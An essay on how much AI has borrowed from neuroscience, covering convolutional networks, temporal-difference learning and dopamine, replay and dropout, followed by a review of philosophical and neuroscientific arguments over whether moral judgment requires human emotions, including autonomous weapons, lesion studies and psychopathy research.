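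*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) goes further by stimulating the brain. The team used a topographic network, whose units have positions on a surface, as cells in the cortex do. They matched locations in the network to electrodes in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, simulated stimulation in the network, and used the results to choose how to stimulate the animals. This biased the monkeys' responses to pictures of objects. The team calls the result a proof of principle, because the signal from the electrodes deteriorated before they could test it more thoroughly.

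Even a clear success would need comparing with simpler methods. If one patch of cortex responds mostly to faces, a map of which patches respond to what might predict that stimulating that patch would make a monkey more likely to report a face. The network's success would count for more than the map's only where the network correctly predicted something the map didn't.

Researchers can apply similar standards to language by removing parts of the model instead of stimulating anyone's brain. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) tests separately whether a model predicts the recordings, whether its pattern of responses across recording sites corresponds to the brain's, and whether removing a particular computation from the model weakens the match. Its three datasets had 8 to 11 people each, which it describes as modest samples. The models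 carried substantial information about brain activity, but in some places they passed only the prediction test. There, an engineer has learned that the model and the brain respond to some of the same things, but has no reason yet to think they use the same computation.

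## What AI has taken from neuroscience, and what it has given back

Neuroscience may have been a good source of ideas for AI even if the resulting networks don't compute as brains do. Its advocates say it has been. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called it "an important driver of progress" in AI, and they changed "important" to "essential" in the journal version of this appeal for funding. Hassabis and his colleagues wrote in 2017 that deep learning and reinforcement learning both grew out of ideas from neuroscience. Gershman reviewed the same history in 2024 and concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

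Part of this disagreement is about words. Hassabis and his colleagues define neuroscience broadly enough to include psychology, so experiments on how rats learn count as neuroscience even if nobody examines the rats' brains. Gershman separates studies of behaviour from biology. His usage is more helpful here, because someone deciding whether to model a machine on the brain needs to know what people learned from studying brains.

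### Convolutional networks

In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel described "simple cells" in the cat's visual cortex. Each responds to light in a small part of the visual field. Light in one region excites the cell and light in an adjacent region usually inhibits it, so the cell responds strongly to an edge in the right place. They later described "complex cells", which respond to an edge over a range of positions. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, a pattern-recognition network from 1980, alternated layers based on the two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this type to read handwritten digits. Gershman calls LeCun's network the first practical convolutional network.

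Such a network slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across an image. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and 1 turns a row of pixels with brightnesses 0, 0, 9 and 9 into the outputs 0, 9 and 0. The 9 marks where dark meets light, and if the edge moves, the 9 moves with it. A pooling step then keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, so a small shift in the edge makes no difference to later layers.

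A filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high fits into an image of 28 by 28 pixels in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. A network with one unit for each position could connect those units to the image in several ways:

| Connections | Weights and biases to learn |
|---|---|
| Each unit receives the whole image and has its own weights | 452,160 |
| Each unit receives a 5 by 5 patch and has its own weights | 14,976 |
| Each unit receives a 5 by 5 patch and all units share the same weights | 26 |

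Limiting each unit to a patch, much as each of Hubel and Wiesel's cells responds to a small area, cuts the total by a factor of about 30. Sharing the weights cuts it by a further factor of 576. With shared weights, training on a pen stroke in the top left corner adjusts the same 26 numbers that detect a stroke in the bottom right. With separate weights, the network would have to learn about strokes in each position separately. Real networks use many filters per layer, but sharing reduces the number of parameters in each filter by the same factor.

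The recordings gave engineers no good reason to share weights, that is, to use the same weights at every position in an image. The cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded had receptive fields (the areas they respond to) that varied in shape as well as size. Some had a long, narrow centre with wide flanks, some had flanks of unequal size, and some had only one excitatory and one inhibitory region. Thirty-six of the cells responded to only one eye, while nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that receptive fields get larger further from the centre of gaze. Gershman notes that Fukushima didn't cite that paper.

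The title of that 1974 paper, which begins "Uniformity of monkey striate cortex", suggests a possible defence of weight sharing. Hubel and Wiesel found that the size of receptive fields grows in proportion to how much of the visual field a given patch of cortex covers. The cortex may therefore repeat one kind of circuit at different scales, in which case identical filters simplify the biology more than they contradict it. But a designer following the biology would have made the filters larger towards the edge of the picture. Some recent vision programs do this, but weight sharing had already been practical without it for decades.

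Hassabis and his colleagues credit the recordings with inspiring the filtering and pooling of visual input. They also credit the layered organisation of the cortex. Gershman doesn't deny that the visual system inspired these networks. But shared weights, backpropagation, larger collections of images and faster computers also helped to make the method work, and none of those came from the recordings from cats. So the brain supplied a lasting part of the design, though perhaps not an irreplaceable one, since engineers already used sliding filters to process signals.

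Neuroscientists then adopted convolutional networks as models of vision, though much of the activity in the visual cortex remains unexplained. Gershman therefore thinks that engineers may still find something useful in the early visual areas, but that they will need ideas from AI to do so.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. A backgammon program that learned only from the final result would have trouble telling which of its moves had been good. Temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, lets it learn at every step by comparing one prediction with the next. The program gives each situation, or state, a value, which is the total future reward it predicts from there. At each step it calculates:

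error = reward + γ × value of next state − value of current state

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then adds a fraction of the error to the value of the current state.

Suppose a tone always comes just before a reward of 10, no further reward follows, and γ is 0.9. The tone arrives without warning, so the moment before it keeps a value of 0.

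| | Error when the tone sounds | Error when the reward is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 |
| After learning | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| After learning, reward omitted | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

If the program adds a tenth of each error, the first reward raises the tone's value from 0 to 1. On the next trial, the error at the reward falls to 9, and an error of 0.9 appears at the tone. Over many trials, the tone's value approaches 10, and the error moves from the reward to the tone.

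Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto developed the method while trying to explain how animals learn. They were interested in effects such as second-order conditioning. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then repeatedly flashes a light before the tone, the animal may start to respond to the light even though food has never followed it. A rule that learned only from food couldn't explain this. With temporal-difference learning, the step from light to tone gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the light gains value from the tone. Hassabis and his colleagues use this example to argue that the method was "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning.

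Gershman tests that claim by comparing two publications by Sutton and Barto, a major 1981 paper on conditioning and a 1990 chapter on the same subject. Both used largely the same experimental findings, but only the chapter used temporal-difference learning. Gershman argues that if the findings had been a powerful source of inspiration, the method should have appeared in 1981. Between the two publications, Sutton and Barto worked out what problem a learner faces when it tries to maximise reward, and that improved their account of animal conditioning.

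This is good evidence that the experiments were not sufficient, but weaker evidence that they were unnecessary, because people can take years to understand a clue they needed. Sutton and Barto might never have worked on predicting rewards from earlier predictions if animals hadn't done something so similar. But the clue came from behaviour. In Marr's terms, it helped to show what a learner has to compute, and revealed very little about how an animal's brain computes it.

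In "A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward" (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the algorithm with recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. Before learning, the neurons fired in a burst when the monkey unexpectedly got juice. After learning, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. This pattern matches all three rows of the table, though less exactly for negative errors, because the neurons fire only a few times a second at rest and their rate has little room to fall.

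Sutton and Barto had developed temporal-difference learning without access to these recordings, and nobody had adjusted it to reproduce the dip, so the match largely avoids the circularity objection. Etter cautions that the match may cover only part of learning. Dopamine may broadcast an error widely, but such a signal probably isn't the main way the brain works out which of its connections to change.

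AI then gave neuroscientists something else to look for. The standard algorithm learns the average reward. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind got better results on video games from programs that learned the whole range of possible rewards. One way to do this is to have some units respond more strongly to positive errors and others to negative ones. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 2 or 10. A unit that weights both kinds of error equally settles at the average, 6. A unit that weights positive errors three times as heavily settles at 8, because 3 × (10 − 8) equals 8 − 2. A unit with the opposite bias settles at 4. If a reward of 7 then arrives, the three units' errors are +1, −1 and +3, respectively.

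In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard looked for the same variety in recordings of dopamine neurons from mice that had received rewards of unpredictable size. They found that the same reward could raise one neuron's firing and lower another's. Variety alone would be modest evidence, because neurons differ in many ways. But the theory also predicted that neurons which amplify positive errors should need a larger reward before their firing rises, and the recordings fitted this too. In this case neuroscientists learned what to look for from an engineering idea, much as Gershman describes.

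### Replay, dropout and two other loans

In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It stored moments of past play and learned from random selections of them, a method called experience replay. Hassabis and his colleagues say this method was "directly inspired" by theories of how the hippocampus and neocortex share the work of memory. The random selection matters because successive moments in a game are very similar. A network that learned from them in order would keep adjusting to whatever was on the screen and could become unstable. Storing past moments also lets the network learn from each one more than once.

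The roboticist Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992, three years before the earlier of the two papers that Hassabis and his colleagues cite for the theory. The theory may well have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but the method probably didn't originate from it. The explanation for replay's success is also statistical, and would be just as good if animals never replayed anything.

Dropout switches off a random selection of units for each training example, so no unit can depend on one particular partner, and the network is less likely to memorise its examples. Hassabis and his colleagues trace the idea to the randomness with which neurons fire. But when its inventors described the method at length in *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), they motivated it by comparison with sexual reproduction, which mixes genes and so favours those that work well with many others.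 Both accounts could be true, but it is hard to give the brain much of the credit, because dropout depends on a very general idea about randomness that people could have found in many places.

Elastic weight consolidation is a better case for the advocates, because it borrows from the biology of synapses. When an animal learns, some of its synapses enlarge and stay that way for months, which may protect what it has learned. The algorithm similarly ties each weight to its old value with a kind of spring, and makes the spring stiffer if the weight was important for an earlier task. Suppose a weight's best value was 2 for the old task and is 6 for the new one. The program might choose the value w that minimises:

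(w − 6)² + stiffness × (w − 2)²

The weight moves only to 3 with a stiffness of 3, but to 5 with a stiffness of one third. This is a specific idea borrowed from what neuroscientists know about memory, but advocates of NeuroAI still count forgetting among AI's unsolved problems.

Hassabis and his colleagues also credit research on visual attention. A monkey moves its attention from place to place rather than processing everything in view equally. Engineers built networks that likewise take a series of "glimpses" of a picture, which helped the networks ignore clutter and reduced the amount of computing. The most successful later design to use the term "attention" is the transformer, but it compares every word with every other at once, which gives up much of the computing saved by selecting one place at a time. The shared name therefore makes the influence of neuroscience look larger than it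 is.

### What convergence can show

Engineers can't copy every detail of the brain, and Gershman points out that this threatens to make claims of inspiration empty, because almost any resemblance can then count as one. He also thinks that nobody can tell which details to copy without already having a computational theory. He therefore recommends a weaker rule, which he calls convergence. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence.

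He thinks the rule is most useful when AI benchmarks can't separate the candidates. If two learning methods perform equally well and only one resembles something in the brain, an engineer has a reason to work more on that one. But he warns against reducing the brain to a single score, because a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. A team rewarded for predicting brain scans might improve its score just by encoding the position of each word.

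The dopamine match is probably the best example of convergence, but it was of limited use to engineers. They already had good evidence that temporal-difference learning worked, because a program trained with it was playing expert backgammon by 1995, two years before the comparison with monkeys appeared. Neuroscientists learned more from the match, which gave them a mathematical account of cells whose role had been unclear.

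If AI and neuroscience fail to converge on an idea, that is even weaker evidence about whether the idea is good. LeCun's 1989 network depended on backpropagation and shared weights, and an engineer who insisted on evidence from the brain would have rejected both. Gershman doesn't recommend insisting on such evidence, since he doesn't treat convergence as necessary.

It is also unclear why engineers and evolution should arrive at the same algorithms. Gershman holds that the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve. If there are only a few good ways to learn from delayed rewards, animals and engineers may find the same one independently. A match would then confirm only that the algorithm suits the problem.

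His own recent example shows how loose convergence can be. Neurons behave somewhat randomly, and researchers have suggested that this randomness helps the brain escape poor solutions, sample from a range of possibilities, explore, or avoid learning its examples too exactly. Engineers use randomness for all of these purposes too. Because randomness has so many possible uses, finding it in both a brain and a machine is weak evidence that it does the same job in each.

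Hassabis and his colleagues go further than Gershman. They would keep working on an algorithm that has performed poorly in machines if the brain relies on it. The best evidence for this approach is the neural network. Other methods did better for long periods, but some researchers kept working on networks partly because the brain is one. A group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists was the first to appreciate what backpropagation meant for intelligence. They got the training method from mathematics, but their interest in the brain helps explain why they were looking for a way to train networks at all. Neuroscience's contribution here was substantial, but this is only one example, and it dates from the 1980s.

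### The exchange as it looked in October 2026

Most of these judgments rest on a few famous cases. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, looked more broadly by analysing citations between the two fields. He reports in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, and much of what AI gets from neuroscience is classical concepts. He writes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in their machinery and operating principles.

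That fits Gershman's view that engineers have lately taken little from the brain, but it complicates his account of what they gave back. Software that helps a laboratory analyse its recordings is useful, but it isn't a theory of what the cells are doing. Both descriptions may be right, because a few theories, such as temporal-difference learning, could have changed neuroscience deeply while most citations went to software.

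The two commentaries listed with Duarte's article on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page are more favourable to neuroscience. One argues that citations may underestimate its influence, and suggests following the people who carried ideas between the fields. This is a fair point, because researchers rarely cite the source of an idea that everyone takes for granted. Hardly anyone who builds a neural network cites McCulloch and Pitts, for example. But tracing people could overestimate the influence, because a researcher with a neuroscience degree may also have good ideas that came from somewhere else.

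The other commentary stresses that the absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience is rising. In an invented example, if such papers went from 1,000 out of 10,000 to 3,000 out of 100,000, their number would triple while their share fell from 10% to 3%. The number is relevant to whether neuroscience still gives engineers ideas and the share to whether it drives the field, but neither shows whether the ideas improved anything. The commentary also notes that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain, but a parallel doesn't show who influenced whom.

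The computational neuroscientist David Sussillo spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding an appointment at Stanford, and he signed the 2022 appeal with Zador and colleagues. The Transmitter's interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (27 October 2026), presents the two fields as having grown apart. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term. This second claim is more modest than calling neuroscience an essential driver of progress, but it is harder to test because it has no date.

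### A record that could favour one side

Advocates would have a much stronger case if neuroscientists published a finding, engineers who hadn't thought of the idea built it into a machine, and the machine then beat the best alternatives with the same data and computing power. Engineers would also need to remove the borrowed part and check that the advantage disappeared. Convolutional networks nearly pass this test for local filters but fail it for shared weights. The separate fast and slow memories and the equivalents of neuromodulators that advocates now recommend would be good ideas to test, because the proposals are already published.

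Sceptics would gain support if engineers solved continual learning or greatly reduced AI's energy use by methods they had worked out themselves, and neuroscientists found counterparts in the brain only afterwards. A single case wouldn't settle much for either side. If this kept happening, funding neuroscience to improve AI would look like a poor investment, though there would still be plenty of other reasons to study the brain.

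The record would also have to include failed attempts to borrow from the brain. Etter says that most breakthroughs in AI were at least somewhat inspired by the brain, but that doesn't show how often brain-inspired ideas succeed. If four in ten did, the brain would be an excellent guide, but if only four in a thousand did, it might be no better than other sources of ideas. Nobody seems to have counted the attempts, and researchers seldom publish failures.

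Engineers also have little reason to try the brain's solutions while they can ignore its limits. Gershman notes that many non-biological methods are more convenient and effective, though they usually use more energy. When Harvard founded the Kempner Institute to study natural and artificial intelligence together, he suggested that its directors restrict its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but they didn't do so.

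## The case that moral judgment needs human moral faculties

A chess or translation program only has to get good results, so its designers can ignore the brain if another method works better. Many philosophers think moral judgment is different, and that a machine without anything like guilt, sympathy or indignation couldn't make a moral judgment at all. But the claim that moral judgment "needs" human moral faculties can mean three things.

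Suppose a care home uses a program to advise staff on how to answer a resident with dementia who keeps asking where her late husband is. The *verdict claim* is that a program without human moral faculties would give unacceptable advice, such as telling her every time that he is dead. The *understanding claim* is that even if the program's advice was good, it couldn't understand why it was good, because it couldn't know what it is like to hear such news. The *answerability claim* is that if the advice was cruel, the program couldn't deserve blame, and the blame would belong to the people who built it or relied on it.

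One of these claims can be true while another is false. A new employee who follows the manual may give the right answer without understanding it, and a six-year-old may understand why she shouldn't hit her brother but be too young to be held legally responsible if she does. Tests of a machine's answers can refute only the verdict claim.

### Moral concepts made of feeling

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for basing morality on feeling in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume wrote that if you look for the fact that makes a wilful murder vicious, you will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no vice until you look inside yourself and find "a sentiment of disapprobation". He also noted that people condemn incest among humans but not among animals, although the family relations are the same. If wrongness consisted in those relations, he argued, incest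 among animals would be wrong too.

Hume thought that reason alone couldn't draw moral distinctions or move anyone to act, and he called it "the slave of the passions". On his view, a machine that only reasoned would lack both the source of moral distinctions and any motive to respect them.

Hume compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which he took to be perceptions in the mind. This comparison supports the understanding claim more than the verdict claim. An optical sensor can sort ripe tomatoes from green ones without knowing what red looks like, and a machine might similarly learn which acts people disapprove of and sort new ones correctly. This would probably be harder than sorting tomatoes, because the acts that people condemn need not share any feature as simple as a wavelength.

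The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgments. Alves (2013), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for making moral judgments*, explains that this is a claim about what it takes to have ordinary moral concepts. On this view, someone who had never felt anger or guilt might use the word "wrong" accurately but wouldn't have the ordinary concept of wrongness.

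Prinz gives emotions such as anger, disgust, guilt and admiration the central role in moral judgment. Prinz (2011) argues that empathy is neither a component nor a necessary cause of moral judgment, and that its biases can make it harmful. People can condemn tax fraud, for example, without imagining any particular victim's suffering. If he is right, engineers who start with empathy may be copying the wrong faculty.

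Some of the evidence for this kind of view comes from hypnosis. In 2005 the psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read an ordinary word, such as "often". The participants judged wrongdoing more harshly when its description contained that word. Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, replies that we can credit these people with moral concepts only if we suppose they would withdraw a verdict if they learned that hypnosis fully explained it. A genuine moral judgment has to respond to reasons, so a flash of disgust isn't enough.

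The effect of irrelevant disgust also seems to be small. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments in 2015, they found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which disappeared once they corrected for unpublished studies.

Jones's reply leaves room for a more refined sentimentalism, on which judging an act wrong means judging that anger or guilt about it would be fitting. A machine would then have to work out when anger is fitting. It is less clear that it would need to get angry itself to do this, given that a teetotaller can tell when someone else has had too much to drink.

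### Agents that feel nothing

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral agency requires feeling, whatever else it requires. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as people do, giving to charity or betraying its friends, but feels nothing. Suppose someone asks a zombie to get off their foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but because it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that the person's pain is its reason for moving. She thinks today's algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

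Véliz argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain. It doesn't require having felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. She adds that a being without feelings can't value anything, so its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. On her view, a being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons, and therefore can't deserve praise or blame.

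In a 2006 study that bears on her starting point, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve people with congenital insensitivity to pain, who have hardly ever felt pain from an injury. The participants knew which described situations would hurt about as well as other people did, and they were about as ready to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched videos of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, they rated the pain lower than other viewers did. So people can know a good deal about pain without having felt much of it, though they may underestimate it when nobody shows it. The participants still had other feelings, such as sadness, so the study can't show what an agent with no feelings would understand.

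Véliz also supports the verdict claim. She thinks a programmer can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons, such as a rule against making people cry. But vaccinating a child is right even if the child cries. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but situations will keep arising that the exceptions don't cover. This objection is strong against a short list of rules but weaker against systems that learn from many examples, although these may also learn a proxy that fails in unfamiliar cases.

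A functionalist would answer that a machine that responds to moral reasons in every way people do is a moral agent. Véliz doubts that anyone will build such a machine. Her more important concern is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and deploy them escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful about how we assign blame, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine could be a moral agent or understand the harm it causes.

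Her argument about punishment is stronger. She says that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues instead that military robots will make mistakes and so should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. The two positions are compatible if blaming a robot is only a way of correcting it, as when a parent scolds a toddler without thinking that the toddler deserves it.

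### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments against letting autonomous weapons decide whom to kill. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the first as follows:

1. To exercise moral judgment, an autonomous weapon would need moral judgment to be codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
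2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons can't exercise moral judgment.

The philosopher John McDowell supported the second premise in 1979, arguing that however subtle a code of conduct is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Purves and his colleagues don't say exactly what moral judgment requires instead, but they mention consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, and they think a programmed robot can have none of these.

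Philosophical Disquisitions disputes the first premise. A machine-learning system can infer patterns from sample cases even if nobody has written those patterns down as principles, and a brain emulation would copy a person's judgment without anyone having to state its rules. Neither method is certain to work, but either might avoid the problem of codifying morality. The argument is therefore stronger against hand-written rules than against machines in general.

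The second argument from Purves and his colleagues concerns motives and doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows the laws of war but is unmoved by the harm he does. They think there would be something wrong with deploying him, and that the same thing would be wrong with deploying a machine. In their view, acting for a reason requires either beliefs and desires or an attitude of taking something to be a reason, and a machine has neither. This supports the understanding claim, because nobody can act for a reason they can't grasp. It doesn't support the verdict claim, since the machine and a good soldier might choose the same targets.

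The objection becomes harder to maintain if the machine chooses better. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgment selects the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misidentifies people, while a machine does so only 5% of the time. If each selects 200 targets, the soldier makes 40 wrongful attacks and the machine 10. Anyone who still prefers the soldier has to think that his motives justify 30 more wrongful attacks. Purves and his colleagues claim only that there is a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, which a large enough moral advantage could outweigh.

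Real soldiers also act from hatred or revenge. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that, if we consider only the reasons for acting, a weapon that can't act for wrong reasons is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. On this view, only ideal soldiers would be preferable to the weapon. The argument is persuasive if a bad motive is worse than no motive, but someone who thinks a person's death should at least matter to whoever causes it may disagree.

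### What brain scans of moral dilemmas show

Neuroscientists can investigate which faculties people use when they make moral judgments. The best-known study, *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene and colleagues, 2001), reports two experiments with nine people in each. Every participant considered 60 dilemmas, some moral and some not, while lying in a scanner. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if it involved harming someone directly and up close, such as pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. They called it "impersonal" if the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

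Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than people who rejected it. Greene and colleagues suggested that those who approved first had to overcome an emotional response. This led to a dual-process theory, in which automatic emotion drives judgments that an act is wrong whatever its benefits, while deliberate reasoning drives judgments that weigh lives saved against lives lost.

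In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that they didn't support this interpretation. The original pattern came largely from a few dilemmas that nearly everyone rejected quickly. Suppose, for example, that people take 6 seconds over a difficult dilemma whichever answer they give, and 3 seconds to reject an absurd one. If half the rejections are of each kind, the average rejection takes 4.5 seconds and the average approval takes 6, even though nobody had to overcome anything to approve.

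Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, accepted the point about response times but defended the dual-process theory. He said his critics had confused the theory with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas, and had no good reason to dismiss later evidence, which included another imaging study and three studies of patients.

Even if the theory is right, it only partly supports the verdict claim. Brain areas have more than one function, so activity in an area linked to emotion is weak evidence that someone felt an emotion. A scan also can't show whether the emotion caused the verdict or followed from it. If deliberate reasoning drives some moral judgments, people reach at least those verdicts without relying mainly on emotion. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, consider the evidence for intuitive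 emotional responses strong but say it doesn't follow that emotional intuition explains all moral judgment. The scans provide hardly any evidence about understanding or answerability.

### Patients whose emotions are damaged

Brain damage is better evidence of what moral judgment depends on, because researchers can see what happens when a faculty is impaired. Adults who lose the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, usually keep their intelligence and knowledge of social rules but show much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment.

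Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six patients with such damage to twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Everyone judged 50 imaginary scenarios: 18 non-moral ones, 11 impersonal moral dilemmas and 21 personal moral dilemmas. The patients' answers differed from the others' only on the 13 personal dilemmas that set a terrible act against a greater benefit. For example, they were more willing to approve of smothering a baby to save a group of people. On the other eight personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of raising it, they answered much as everyone else did.

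This counts against a strong version of the verdict claim, because the patients gave ordinary answers in most cases despite their reduced feelings. Their unusual answers weren't clearly unacceptable either, since many moral philosophers would also choose to save the larger number.

However, Young and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients with damage to the same region judged failed attempts to harm people, including attempted murder, as more permissible than other people did. Few moral theories would support that judgment. Without the usual emotional response, the patients seem to have given too little weight to harmful intentions when no harm resulted.

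The patient's age at the time of the damage may matter even more. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, studied people who had suffered this damage while growing up. These patients were more likely than others to approve of breaking a moral rule or physically hurting someone for their own benefit. People who suffered the damage as adults rejected such acts at normal rates. One explanation is that people need these feelings to learn right from wrong as children, but can later apply much of what they learned without them.

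This makes the adult patients a poor model of a machine that never had any feelings. The patients with early damage are a closer comparison, and their verdicts were worse. But a machine doesn't have to learn as a child does. It might learn from the recorded judgments of millions of people whose feelings were intact, and researchers can test how well this works by examining language models' moral answers.

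### Whether people with psychopathy know right from wrong

People with psychopathy feel little guilt or sympathy but often reason well. Researchers have tested whether they can tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from conventional wrongs, such as wearing pyjamas to work. They usually ask whether the act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. Most people, including quite young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would not.

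In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether ten psychopathic and ten other inmates of British high-security hospitals distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. He expected the psychopaths to treat moral wrongs as conventions, but they tended to treat conventions as moral, saying that both kinds of act would be wrong even with permission. They were also less likely than the other inmates to explain a wrong by mentioning the victim's welfare. Blair suggested that they couldn't tell the two kinds apart and, hoping for release, played it safe by condemning both.

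In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl prevented participants from condemning everything by telling them that half of the listed acts were morally wrong and asking them to pick which. Among 109 prisoners, the total psychopathy score didn't predict performance, but some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. In a 2010 study by Maaike Cima and colleagues, 14 psychopathic offenders also judged moral dilemmas much as 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people did.

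These results weaken the verdict claim, at least as a claim about guilt and sympathy. They don't refute it, because Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that psychopaths, like the patients with early brain damage, were more willing to approve of harming others for their own gain. The test that Blair and Aharoni used may also be too easy, since a person could pass it by remembering which acts upset other people.

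Véliz thinks psychopathy supports her position. She follows the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths can report what others think is wrong but don't appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons, and so are not full moral agents. The evidence is consistent with this, since the prisoners only had to classify acts, and Blair's participants seldom mentioned the victims. But courts generally hold psychopaths responsible for their crimes, so either the courts are mistaken or an agent can be responsible without moral emotions.

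Psychopaths can't show what happens without any feeling, because they still feel pleasure, anger and pain. Véliz notes that those who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous, which might mean that moral emotions require some sensitivity to pain. This is only a correlation, and something else could cause both.

### Machines with something to lose

If moral judgment does need human faculties, engineers might try to build them. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose robots with soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors, which would have to look after themselves. The idea is based on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their temperature, energy and other conditions within the limits they need to survive. Damasio regards feelings as the mind's expression of how well this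 process is going. A robot that had to keep itself within similar limits might have an equivalent of feeling, and things could then go well or badly for the robot itself.

Their 2019 paper is a proposal. In a later simulation, Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven built a network that classified handwritten digits. The digits it encountered could raise or lower its learning rate, so classifying them correctly helped it protect its ability to learn. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the correct labels kept changing. This shows that vulnerability can help a learner, but the simulation didn't include anyone else for the network to care about.

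Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, studied when agents help each other in three simple simulated worlds. Each agent had to maintain its own condition, such as its energy. In some versions, an agent could observe its partner's condition. In others, the partner's condition also affected its own. The agents helped each other only in the second case.

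An invented example shows why. Suppose an agent tries to minimise its distress:

distress = (own energy shortfall)² + w × (partner's energy shortfall)²

The agent is 2 units short of energy and its partner is 8 units short. The agent has 2 units of food to eat or give away.

| Weight w on the partner's shortfall | Distress if the agent eats | Distress if it gives | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
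| 0 (it only observes) | 0 | 4 | Eats |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 | Eats |
| 0.5 | 32 | 22 | Gives |

The experiment supports the Humean point that knowing about someone's need doesn't by itself provide a motive to meet it. But a designer could get the same behaviour from a rule such as "give food to anyone more than 5 units short", so the result doesn't show that good conduct requires anything like empathy. The agents also don't judge anything. An agent with a high enough w would feed a partner who was hungry only because it had thrown away someone else's food.

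### Empathy modelled on mirror neurons

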